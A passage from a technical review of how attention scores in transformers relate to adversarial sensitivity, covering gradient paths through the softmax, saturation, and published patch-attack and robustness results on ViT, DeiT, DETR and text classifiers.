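| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.05 | −1.17 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −4 | 0.08 | −0.35 | +0.50 |

With a key factor of 0.05, the bracketed terms in the formula are 1.025 for the first two tokens and 0.775 for the third. The gradients keep the same order as the attention scores and are nearly proportional to them. With a key factor of 1, the bracketed terms are 1.5, 1.5 and −3.5. The third token's gradient is now larger in magnitude than the second's, although the third token receives half as much attention.

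The attention path can also make a token less sensitive. As the key factor rises from 0.05, the third token's gradient shrinks to zero at about 0.22, then grows with the opposite sign and overtakes the second token's at about 0.86.

The last column shows a removal test that deletes a token and rescales the remaining attention scores to sum to 1. The change in $f$ is

$$-\frac{\alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t - f)}{1-\alpha_t} .$$

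The numerator is the derivative of $f$ with respect to the dot product, which belongs to the attention path. The value path doesn't appear. Removing the third token has four times the effect of removing the second, but their gradients are close in size when the key factor is 1, and the second token's gradient is larger when the key factor is 0.05. All three columns come from the same attention scores, so a map of those scores cannot match them all.

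Lopardo and colleagues also derive LIME scores for their model. LIME, a common method for explaining predictions, replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, they find that a word's LIME score is about 1.5 times the difference between its weighted contribution $\alpha_t\, w\cdot v_t$ and the placeholder's. If the placeholder contributed nothing, the three tokens' scores would be proportional to 0.7, 0.2 and −0.4.

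From these formulas, Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbation methods such as LIME give more useful explanations than attention scores alone. One reason is that attention is always positive, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. Another is that the model transforms the attended values further before producing an output, and attention scores don't reflect this. In one text given to a sentiment classifier, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but LIME and all four gradient measures did not.

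The missing sign matters less for adversarial sensitivity, because an attacker can push a pixel in either direction. The later transformations are a bigger problem, because with several heads they can change the ranking of the tokens. With one head, they amount to a factor that all tokens share.

### How large is the attention path?

Lovisotto and colleagues measured the two paths in three trained ViT models and three trained DeiT models, which are similar in design to ViT but trained differently. For each layer, they computed the ratio of the attention path to the value path, took the median over tokens and heads, and averaged the medians over 100 images.

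In the first eight of the twelve layers, the attention path was 0.03 to 0.08 times the size of the value path, and typically about one twentieth. The ratio then rose in most models, and in the last layer it ranged from 0.10 in DeiT-B to 0.47 in ViT-S. The comparison leaves out the value matrix and the loss, so it indicates the attention path's usual size, not its exact share of any particular loss gradient.

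In the three-token example, the median ratio is 0.025 with the smaller key factor and 0.5 with the larger one, which roughly covers the measured range. Early and middle layers are near the first case, where the gradient follows attention, and some last layers are near the second, where it doesn't. Individual tokens can still be far from the median. With the smaller key factor, the third token's attention path is 0.225 times its value path, nine times the median, because its contribution is far from the average.

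Lovisotto and colleagues concluded from these numbers that an attack that follows the gradient mostly changes the content that tokens pass on and does little to change where attention goes, because when the attention path is this small, the gradient is almost what it would be if the attention scores were constants. They suspected that such attacks miss a serious weakness, and tested this by rewarding the attack for redirecting attention.

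### Adversarial patches that redirect attention

Each adversarial patch in their main experiment measured 16 by 16 pixels, sat in the top left corner, and replaced exactly one of the squares that the transformer cuts. It covered 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. The ordinary version of the attack raised only the classification loss. The other version added a term that rewarded a large dot product between the class token's query and the key of the altered token. Both ran for 250 steps on 1,000 images, with and without momentum, a common improvement that averages the gradient over recent steps. The robust accuracies, in per cent, were:

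| Model | No attack | Loss only | With attention term | Loss only, momentum | With attention term, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |

The attacks with the attention term cut accuracy to as low as 0% on the two smallest models, but the ordinary attack with momentum had already brought it to 0% and 1.5%, so little of that drop can be attributed to attention. The effect was clearer on ViT-B. Without momentum, the attention term reduced accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%, and on larger images, where the patch covered only 0.17% of the area, from 31.2% to 13.0%. Targeting a route that made up about a twentieth of the gradient in most layers therefore had a large effect.

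The benefit was only 2 to 4 points on DeiT-B, and a version of the term that targeted every token's query instead of the class token's weakened the attack with momentum. When the attacker wanted one specific wrong class, the term gave no consistent gain, and on ViT-B without momentum the attack success rate fell from 30.0% to 19.5%. Lovisotto and colleagues tried only one target class, and suggest that the two parts of the loss may need different weights for targeted attacks.

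They also moved the patch from the corner to the centre of the image, where the main object in a photograph tends to be. Under the strongest attack, ViT-B's accuracy was 0.1% with the patch in the corner and 0.2% with it in the centre, while DeiT-B's was 13.1% in the corner and 11.7% in the centre. The move had a much larger effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network without attention, whose accuracy under attack fell from 49.0% to 31.1%. This suggests that the attention a region receives in the unaltered image poorly predicts its sensitivity when the perturbation budget is this large. The evidence is indirect, because the study doesn't report how much attention either region received before the attack, and ViT-B had almost no accuracy left to lose.

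*DRIFT* (2026) provides such a measurement for one attack on π0, a robot-control model. In the unaltered camera image, the area chosen for the adversarial patch received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl", the object the robot had to pick up. The area would have received 3.5% if attention were spread evenly, so an attention map of the original image would have ranked it below average. With the optimised patch in place, its share was 28 to 33% over the first three steps of a failed run. In a single softmax, a rise from 1.7% to 30% requires the area's dot products to increase by about 3.2. However, the reported shares are averages over heads and layers, and come from only one run.

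Lovisotto and colleagues found the largest effect of redirected attention in DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. They measured detection quality by mean average precision, where higher is better, and excluded detections that mostly overlapped the adversarial patch. They used 100 images, and the largest patch covered less than 0.64% of the image area. With a ResNet-101 backbone, DETR scored 54.4 without an attack and 31.8 when the patch was optimised only for the detection loss. The score fell to 2.1 when the attack also drew attention toward one token in the first transformer layer. Optimising the patch only to draw attention, without the detection loss, also gave 2.1.

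To check that the damage passed through the targeted token, they replaced that token with its counterpart from the unaltered image. The score recovered to 50.7 after the attention-only attack but only to 33.4 after the ordinary attack, so the ordinary attack also worked through other tokens. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack on detection transformers that uses an imperceptible perturbation instead of a visible patch. It degrades the detectors by driving their encoder attention toward a chosen pattern.

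### Why a small gradient can hide a large effect

The shape of the softmax links attention to the gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that when only one key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope at attention score $\alpha$ is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Where the curve is flat, the softmax is saturated and the gradient is close to zero. However, the gradient describes only the slope at the starting point, not what happens further along the curve.

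If a token's attention score is 0.001, the slope of the score with respect to the dot product is also about 0.001, so the linear estimate after the dot product rises by 7 is about 0.008. The rise actually multiplies the odds, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, by $e^7 \approx 1097$, which brings the score to 0.52, about 65 times the linear estimate. Similarly, if a token's score is 0.999 and the dot product falls by 7, the linear estimate barely changes, but the score drops to 0.48.

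How well attention predicts sensitivity depends on the perturbation budget. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a token with a small attention score $\alpha$ gets a large one only after its dot product rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a token with 1% of the attention and 6.9 for one with 0.1%. At first order, both paths give the 0.1% token a tenth of the 1% token's weight. But the attacker needs to raise its dot product only 1.5 times as much for it to capture about half the attention. A large budget can therefore remove most of the protection that low attention gives against a small budget.

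Trained vision transformers seem to allow such large shifts. Lovisotto and colleagues examined the product of the query and key matrices, which determines how strongly a change in a token can affect the dot products. In the first layer of ViT-B, training raised this product's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, from 0.8 to 61. They also found that queries and keys can form two separate clusters. Moving one key toward the query cluster then raises its dot product with nearly all the queries at once, so a single altered token can draw attention from across the image.

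Yudin and colleagues calculated how strongly the softmax can respond to small changes in the dot products. For two tokens with attention $p$ and $1-p$, the largest response is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 when the attention is split equally but only 0.002 when $p$ is 0.001. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) notes that when one token has nearly all the attention, the derivatives vanish for every token, including that one. The response is also weak when attention is spread evenly over many tokens. For 196 patches with equal attention, the largest response is 1/196, or about 0.005.

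Kramár and colleagues tested this idea in language models by replacing individual queries and keys with those from another prompt and comparing the change in output with the gradient's estimate. In Pythia-12B, the gradient estimate gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects, and replacing these often changed attention substantially. Most of these errors disappeared when they recalculated the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model. The errors therefore came mainly from the gradient's approximation of the softmax, as expected from saturation.

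A second result from language models suggests that optimised changes rely on attention more than ordinary ones do. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied a model's internal state at one position from one sentence to another and measured the effect on the output. With all later attention scores frozen, 90% of the effect remained. They then trained single directions in the state so that copying only the component along that direction pushed the output as far as possible toward the other sentence's answer. Copying this component usually had a larger effect than copying the entire state, and freezing the attention scores removed 58% of the excess. The results cover six small models and more than 18,000 combinations of layer and position. An image attack is also an optimisation, but it can change internal states only through the pixels.

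For vision transformers, the best evidence is a comparison between two losses with the same goal. Patch-Fool, a related attack, rewards high attention scores after the softmax, where the gradient can be close to zero. The loss used by Lovisotto and colleagues rewards high dot products before the softmax, where saturation doesn't reduce the gradient. When both were optimised in the same way, ViT-B's accuracy was 17.5% under Patch-Fool's loss and 0.1% under theirs, while DeiT-B's was 52.9% and 13.1%. The losses also differ in other ways, including how they combine heads and layers. The attack by Lovisotto and colleagues also depended heavily on rescaling the queries and keys to a common size. Without that step, ViT-B's accuracy was still about 80%. Saturation probably explains part of the gap between the two losses, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

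Rounding makes the problem worse. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Jain and Dutta (2024) attribute weak results from several well-known attacks to numbers in the softmax that are too small for the computer to represent. The computer rounds these numbers to zero, so they provide no signal to an attack that follows the gradient, and the model can appear more robust than it is.

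Training that pushes attention toward saturation raises the same question. Yudin and colleagues trained a ViT-B on small images from 100 classes with a penalty that drives attention scores away from the middle of the range, either toward a single token or toward an even spread. The penalty raised robust accuracy from 27.5% to 32.6% under a four-step attack with a budget of 2/255, but only from 2.1% to 3.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. This pattern would fit a penalty that makes gradients less useful to a weak attack without removing much of the sensitivity, although the second gain might also be small because AutoAttack left so little accuracy.

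### From one layer to a full model

The formula for one head doesn't apply unchanged to a model with many heads and layers, even at a very small perturbation budget, where saturation is harmless.

With several heads, the gradient is a sum of terms that can have opposite signs. Suppose two heads have value factors of 1 and −1, and ignore the attention path. If both heads give patch A an attention score of 0.5, the two terms cancel and its gradient is zero. If the first head gives patch B a score of 0.3 and the second gives it zero, B's gradient averaged over the heads is 0.15. An attention map averaged over the heads gives A 0.5 and B 0.15, although only B is sensitive. In a real model the factors are vectors that point in different directions, so the terms rarely cancel completely. But attention scores are never negative, so a map of them can't show any cancellation.

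Residual connections give a patch additional routes to the output, because its content stays in its token and can reach the class token in a later layer. It can also pass through other patch tokens first. Suppose the class token's attention weight in the second layer is 0.01 on a patch and 0.2 on each of three other tokens, and each of those three had a weight of 0.5 on that patch in the first layer. The indirect routes have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, thirty times that of the direct route. Attention rollout adds up routes like these but omits the value and output matrices, which can shrink a route's contribution to the actual gradient or reverse its sign.

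The gradient can also be unreliable when effects along different routes oppose each other. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. A linear estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, gives a total of only 0.01. Kramár and colleagues identified such cancellation, along with saturation, as a reason gradients missed important components. In one of the worst misses they corrected, the direct effect was about twelve times the total.

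The third complication is that layers mix patches. The formula gives the gradient at a token as it enters an attention layer. Beyond the first layer, backpropagation spreads a large gradient at one token over the pixels of many patches. The query is also no longer fixed, because the class token now contains information from the image.

Lopardo and colleagues tested how well the relationship holds in a deeper model by training a text classifier with six layers and six heads. For one negative film review, they compared each word's average attention in the first layer with its LIME score. The Pearson correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 with the absolute values of the LIME scores. Attention and importance were still related in the six-layer model, at least for that review and that measure, but were far from proportional.

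## Which patch of a vision transformer is the weakest?

In a single attention layer, the tokens that receive the most attention tend to be the most sensitive to tiny changes. Two studies of image classifiers, from 2021 and 2022, looked for weak patches using a far larger change, in which the attacker could completely rewrite one 16 by 16 pixel patch. One study compared ways of choosing the patch, and the other attacked every patch in turn. In both, the patch was one of the squares the transformer divides the image into, so the attacker controlled exactly one token.

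### Choosing by attention, by gradient or at random

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, attacked three sizes of DeiT on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. To choose a patch by attention, they added up the attention scores that its token received from every token, in every head of the fifth layer, and took the patch with the highest total. They compared this with taking the patch with the highest gradient saliency (the average absolute gradient over its pixels) and with taking a random patch. The attack then ran for 250 steps and raised only the classification loss, so attention influenced which patch it altered but not how. For comparison, they attacked ResNets, which have no attention scores, at random and high-saliency patches. The robust accuracies, in per cent, were:

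| Model | No attack | Random patch | Highest saliency | Highest attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.0 | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 |
| DeiT-S | 79.5 | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 |
| DeiT-B | 81.9 | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.8 | 20.43 | 12.66 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 31.57 | 24.00 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 32.09 | 22.64 | – |

Choosing the patch by attention gave the strongest attack on all three DeiTs, but it beat a random patch by only 1.2, 1.2 and 2.6 percentage points. These gaps are 1.6 to 2.2 standard errors, by the same rough calculation as for SAGA, the attack on multimodal models. They are small partly because attacking a random patch already left little accuracy to remove. In relative terms, accuracy was 23% lower with the attention-chosen patch than with a random one on DeiT-Ti, 16% lower on DeiT-S and 11% lower on DeiT-B. Attention therefore seems to help identify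 weak patches, but an attacker who chose at random would do almost as well.

Choosing the patch by saliency did worse than choosing it at random on DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, and no better on DeiT-B. The gap on DeiT-S is 4.3 points, about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. On the ResNets, choosing by saliency lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points more than choosing at random did.

Gradients are only reliable for small changes, so their failure here is unsurprising, but they still work on ResNets with the same unlimited budget. One possible reason for the difference is that the attention path contributes little to the gradient in most layers of a transformer, as Lovisotto and colleagues measured, while an unlimited attack can make full use of that path. This could explain why saliency was uninformative on the DeiTs, but not why it did worse than chance on DeiT-S.

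Fu and colleagues also compared attacks using maps from different layers of DeiT-B. Maps from the first six layers led to robust accuracies between 21.0% (layer 5) and 24.0% (layer 2), and maps from later layers generally made the attack weaker, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the mixing of patches in those layers. In SAGA, the early layer was the one whose maps poorly indicated where to attack, but those maps came from a language model rather than a vision transformer.

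The differences among the early layers are probably too small to interpret. Layer 1 gave 21.3%, close to the best result, while layer 2 was barely better than a random patch. Layer 5 gave 22.1% in the main comparison but 21.0% in the layer comparison, for what appears to be the same setting. If repeating an experiment can shift the result by a point, much of the advantage of attention over a random choice could also be variation between runs.

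Optimizing the attack to draw attention to the altered patch had a slightly larger effect than choosing the patch by attention. It lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%, but only after Fu and colleagues adjusted the gradients so that this goal did not conflict with causing errors. When they simply added the two losses, accuracy was 63.5%, so optimizing for attention can make an attack less effective.

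### Attacking every position

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, attacked all 196 patch positions separately. They trained two DeiTs and two ResNets of similar size with the same recipe, so differences in training could not explain the results. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps with no limit on how much the patch could change, and it succeeded if the model misclassified an image it had previously classified correctly. Attacks on a single patch succeeded on 61.5% of images for DeiT-small and 63.3% for DeiT-tiny, compared with 30.6% for ResNet50 and 39.4% for ResNet18.

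The published version of *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* gives the success rate at each position for the two smaller models. Averaging over parts of those grids gives:

| Position of the attacked patch | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 71% | 19% |
| Central 4 by 4 block | 65% | 53% |
| Range over all positions | 45–75% | 17–60% |

Attacks on ResNet18 succeeded almost three times as often in the centre as in a corner, while attacks on DeiT-tiny succeeded slightly more often in the corners. Each reported average covers 19,600 attacked images, which is consistent with 100 images at each of 196 positions. With 100 images per position, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 percentage points between positions. The observed standard deviation is 5.7 points on DeiT-tiny and 9.2 on ResNet18, so most of the variation on DeiT-tiny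 may be noise.

ImageNet photographs usually have their main object in the centre, which could explain why ResNet was weakest there. Gu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on images selected by the object's position. ResNet was still weakest in the centre when the objects were in the corners, and DeiT was still nearly equally weak across the image when the objects were exactly in the centre. They suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's neurons than outer pixels do, whereas every patch in a DeiT can interact equally with every other patch.

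The test with centred objects rules out a strong link between DeiT's weak patches and the main object, where attention maps are often bright, because such a link would have produced a peak in the success rate at the middle of the image. It does not rule out a link to high-attention tokens scattered over the background, because an average over images can hide large differences within each one. If half the patches in every image were weak, but a different half each time, every position would show a success rate of 50%. Fu and colleagues chose the patch separately for each image, which does test for such a link, and found a small effect.

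Gu and colleagues optimised a new perturbation for each position. When they moved a finished perturbation by a single pixel, it succeeded on only 0.3% of images for DeiT-small. When they moved it by 16 pixels, so that it exactly covered the next patch, it succeeded on 8.4% for DeiT-small and 29.2% for DeiT-tiny, but on less than 1% for either ResNet. This makes sense because a transformer converts every patch into a token with the same matrix, so the same pixels produce the same content wherever they line up with the grid. Position still matters somewhat, since Fu and colleagues found that perturbations made for the central patch worked better on neighbouring patches than on distant ones.

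An attack optimised in place but not aligned with the grid succeeded on 47.9% of images for DeiT-small, down from 61.5%. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) later used a generator network to make adversarial patches that work anywhere in the image without having to align with the grid.

More recent tests suggest that a patch's position matters more when the attacker can't adapt its pixels to that position. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made adversarial patches at positions across ImageNet images. One patch, covering 5% of the image, fooled a ResNet-50 on 39% of images at a random position and 46% when a segmentation model placed it on the object. At least one position worked for 84% of images, so the best position was much more effective than a reasonable guess, but this release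 covered only a ResNet. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tested generated patches on traffic signs and found that placement guided by a gradient-based heatmap beat random and central placement on models that included vision transformers. Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage for attention-guided placement in a robot-control model.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, tested adversarial patches on robot controllers that learn to predict how a scene will change. Patches optimised separately for each of four positions worked at all four, but patches moved to a new position without further optimisation failed. The controllers' image encoder isn't a standard vision transformer, but the result matches Gu and colleagues' finding on DeiT. A position can look safe because the patch tested there was optimised for a different one.

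### How the altered patch draws attention

Gu and colleagues attribute DeiT's uniform weakness to attention. They argue that the attack draws attention to the altered patch, so how much attention the patch had before matters little. Attention rollout maps of example images show a bright spot at the altered patch. To measure the effect, they calculated the share of the total absolute gradient inside the altered patch and how often that patch contained the largest gradient in the image.

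| Model | Share of total gradient in altered patch | Altered patches with the largest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1.98% | 8.30% |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04% | 3.67% |
| ResNet50 | 0.42% | 0.17% |
| ResNet18 | 0.24% | 0.01% |

If the gradient were spread evenly, each patch would have 0.51% of it. The altered patch had almost four times that share on DeiT-small and twice that on DeiT-tiny, but less than an even share on the ResNets.

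This supports the explanation, though less strongly than Gu and colleagues suggest. Their analysis assumes that the altered token ends up with nearly all the attention. But on DeiT-small the altered token held only 2% of the gradient, and more than 90% of the time the largest gradient was on another token. The altered token could still have nearly all the attention, because gradients are small when the softmax is saturated. The effect may also be limited to part of the network, since *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* reports that adversarial patches are active in only a few layers.

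Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of natural corruption at the highest severity to randomly chosen patches. Rollout maps showed that DeiT-small gave the corrupted patches less attention, the opposite of its response to adversarial patches. With 32 corrupted patches, it misclassified only 1.8% of images, compared with 3.7% for ResNet50. With four adversarial patches, it misclassified 100%. A patch's vulnerability therefore depends much more on the effect an attacker can produce by changing it than on how much the model needs its original content.

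As a remedy, Gu and colleagues divided the dot products by a temperature $T$ slightly above 1 before the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly. Suppose the altered token's dot product is 5 and those of the other 196 tokens are 0. With $T = 1$ it receives

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+196} \approx 0.43$$

of the attention. With $T = 1.3$, the highest value they tried, it receives 0.19. In their tests, smoothing reduced the attack's success and rarely hurt accuracy on unaltered images. It makes the attack harder but doesn't close off the route, since an attacker who raised the dot product to 6.5 would regain the original 0.43.

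*PatchGuard* (2025) found that brain scans on which a vision transformer spread its last-layer attention over more tokens were less vulnerable to attack, with or without adversarial training. These scans may also differ from the others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the results of changing the temperature in the same model.

Comparisons with other architectures also support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that attention, rather than the division into patches, makes DeiT vulnerable. Swin Transformers, which restrict attention to local windows that shift between layers, were about as robust as convolutional networks, and smoothing their attention made little difference. MLP-Mixer, which divides the image into patches but has no attention, was fooled on 31.4% of images, about the same as ResNet50.

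Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, 2021) found a smaller difference between architectures. Their attack on one patch, also without a limit on the change, reduced accuracy to 17.3% for DeiT, 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 26.9% for MLP-Mixer. With only 300 images, the gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 is less than one standard error. They chose the patch by the size of its gradient. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, choosing patches this way made attacks stronger on ResNets but not on DeiTs, so Joshi and colleagues' test may understate how vulnerable DeiT is relative to a ResNet.

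Comparing architectures can't show how the damage travels within one model. Lu and colleagues tested this directly by restoring parts of the attention calculation to their original values. The encoder in their study has an attention layer at its narrowest point. They compared this layer's output with and without an adversarial patch that covered 6.5% of the input. Let $A$ be the attention scores, $V$ the values and $\Delta$ the change caused by the patch. Leaving out the residual connection and the output matrix, the change in the output is

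$$\Delta(AV) = A\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,V + \Delta A\,\Delta V .$$

The first term is the value path and the second is the attention path. The third term appears only when the scores and the values both change. For a small perturbation, it is a product of two small numbers, so the gradient does not include it, but it was the largest of the three terms in Lu and colleagues' attack.

The joint term can dominate. Suppose a token has 1% of the attention and a value of 1, and an attack raises its attention to 50% and changes its value to −9. For this token alone, the value path changes the output by 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1, the attention path by 0.49 × 1 = 0.49, and the joint term by 0.49 × (−10) = −4.9. The original attention score of 1% has almost no influence on the total change.

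An adversarial patch in a corner of one camera view cut the success rate of the robot controller FastWAM from 97.7% to zero on 40 simulated tasks, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 81.5%. Less than 1% of the squared change caused by the adversarial patch lay outside the patch's area before the attention layer, but 71% did after it. With the random patch, the share stayed at 0.8%. Restoring either the original attention scores or the original values removed much of the adversarial patch's effect on the encoder's output and the robot's actions, as expected if the attack needs to change both.

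This helps explain why Fu and colleagues found a slight advantage in choosing patches by attention, while Gu and colleagues found nearly uniform success rates across patches. An attacker benefits from starting with a patch that already receives a lot of attention, but an unlimited attack can create most of the attention it needs.

### Does the pattern hold for smaller budgets?

Fu and colleagues repeated their attack on one patch with an L-infinity budget, still choosing the patch by attention on DeiT and by saliency on ResNet. The robust accuracies, in per cent, were:

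| Budget | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| 16/255 | 60.6 | 43.7 |
| 32/255 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| No limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |

DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 at small perturbation budgets but less robust at large ones. When the budget goes from 32/255 to unlimited, DeiT-S's accuracy falls by almost 40 points, compared with 11 for ResNet-50. We would expect this if large perturbations let the attacker take over a transformer's attention, a mechanism ResNet-50 lacks. However, the experiment did not measure attention at each budget, so it doesn't confirm this explanation.

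The distribution of the changes also matters. When an attack altered about 250 pixels, roughly one patch's worth, all within a single patch, accuracy was 7.9% on DeiT-S and 24.0% on ResNet-50. When it could alter pixels anywhere in the image, accuracy fell to 3.6% and 0.2%, a much larger drop for the ResNet. Changing a single patch is already close to the worst case for the transformer, perhaps because it gives the attacker full control of one token.

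Gu and colleagues also tested a budget of 8/255. Attacks on a single patch succeeded on 4.1% of images for DeiT-small and 11.2% for DeiT-tiny, compared with about 3% for each ResNet. Attacks on an area of 32 by 32 pixels succeeded on 38.7% and 46.8% of images for the DeiTs and 20.9% and 26.0% for the ResNets. The DeiTs were weaker even at this budget, whereas Fu and colleagues found the ResNets weaker. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues used saliency to find weak patches in the ResNets. They also used the ResNets' official weights, while Gu and colleagues retrained theirs with DeiT's recipe.

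Neither study shows whether DeiT's patches are equally weak at a budget of 8/255. Gu and colleagues mapped weakness by patch position only for unlimited changes, and Fu and colleagues compared choosing patches by attention, by saliency and at random only for unlimited changes. The first-order formula suggests that patches may differ more at small budgets, since gradients can vary greatly across an image.

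Comparing the two studies doesn't establish such differences, because Fu and colleagues' attack succeeded more often even on random patches. Without a limit on the perturbation, it fooled DeiT-S on 91% of the images the model had classified correctly, compared with 61.5% in Gu and colleagues' test. Fu and colleagues' attack or model must differ in some other way that makes success more likely. That could also explain why, at 8/255, their attack on the patch with the most attention fooled the model on about 16% of those images, four times the average rate in Gu and colleagues' test. A fair test would repeat the comparison of attention, saliency and random choice at 8/255.

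### Attention under small perturbations

An attention map of the original image can guide an attack only if it stays accurate as the attack changes the image. It largely does for ordinary attacks with small perturbation budgets. Fu and colleagues perturbed whole images by up to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one of the 255 steps in a colour value. In the DeiT-S example they show, this barely changed the attention maps in any layer, whereas rewriting a single patch changed them visibly.

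Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, measured this stability by computing attention rollout on DeiT-S before and after three kinds of attack and correlating each pair of maps. One attack changed the pixels directly, and the other two changed the strength or the alignment (phase) of the wave patterns that make up the image. The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.8 of a colour step. The average Pearson correlations were 0.918 for the pixel attack, 0.886 for the phase attack and 0.873 for the strength attack.

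These correlations may overstate how stable attention is. A few bright spots that stay in place can keep Pearson's coefficient high, and rollout averages away changes in individual heads. The results also provide little evidence that attacks work better when they disturb attention more. In Kim and colleagues' averages, the strength attack disturbed the attention maps more than the phase attack did, even though it was mostly the weaker of the two. This contradicts their suggestion that the phase attack is so effective because it disturbs the maps most. The pixel attack, to which this DeiT-S was particularly vulnerable, disturbed them least.

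A small perturbation can therefore cause an error while leaving the attention map mostly intact, presumably by changing the content that tokens pass on. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that perturbations had subtle, localised effects in the first layers of ViT-B and grew in later layers. If so, attention maps from early layers should stay accurate for longer during an attack, which is another reason to prefer them when choosing a patch.

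The attacks that Kim and colleagues tested were designed only to cause a wrong answer, not to change attention. *Corrupting Attention*, an August 2026 study of detection transformers, tested an attack designed to change attention directly. The attack ran for ten steps and could alter every pixel by up to 8/255. Its objective was to push the attention of tokens on detected objects toward a chosen pattern, regardless of the detector's output. On DETR, making that attention uniform reduced mean average precision from 42.1 to 0.97. Random noise with the same 8/255 limit reduced it only to 39.9.

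Other patterns did similar damage. Reversing the order of the attention scores reduced precision to 1.28, shuffling them reduced it to 2.58, and moving the peak to the least-attended token reduced it to 2.48. Targeting only the last of the six encoder layers reduced precision to 0.97, while targeting any one of the others left it between 2.6 and 7.4. As in Lovisotto and colleagues' experiments, the attack worked better on the dot products than on the scores after the softmax, where making attention uniform reduced precision only to 7.96. The attack also worked on a larger detector, DINO with a Swin-L backbone, whose attention reads only a few sampled points per token. Its precision fell from 56.8 to 1.44.

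*Corrupting Attention* concludes that the weakness lies in the attention structure, but the damage could also come from changes to the content of the tokens. AFOG, an earlier attack that raises the detection loss, reduced DETR's precision to 4.1 with the same budget and number of steps, so it achieved 38 of the 41 points of damage without targeting attention. Any change to the pixels also changes the content of the tokens, and the study doesn't test what happens when the original attention scores are restored, as Lu and colleagues did. Its perturbation covers the whole image, so the results don't rank regions by sensitivity.

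They do show that a small budget does not guarantee a stable attention map. Even at 2/255, the attack did more damage to DETR than AFOG did at 8/255. A map of the original image may stay accurate during an attack designed only to cause a wrong answer but become useless during one that targets attention, even if both attacks change the pixels by the same small amount.

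## Attention compared with gradients and with removal

Much of the evidence on how attention relates to importance comes from comparing attention scores with gradients or with the effect of deleting part of the input. Both comparisons take less computation than attacking every region of an image separately. Researchers made both on text classifiers before they turned to images.

### Recurrent and averaging encoders

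In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models on ten text datasets, including film reviews, hospital records and reading-comprehension questions. Each model had one attention layer on top of an encoder, which turns words into vectors. The main encoder was a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information from other words. For comparison, they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so only the attention-weighted average combines information across words.

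Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention score with two measures of importance. The gradient measure is the rate at which the output changes as the word's input is scaled up or down, ignoring the sign. They held the attention scores constant when calculating it, so it covers the value path but not the attention path. For the leave-one-out measure, they deleted the word, ran the model again and recorded the change in the output. They calculated Kendall's coefficient within each text and averaged it over the texts. Where a cell below has two values, each is for one of the two classes of text.

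| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
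| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

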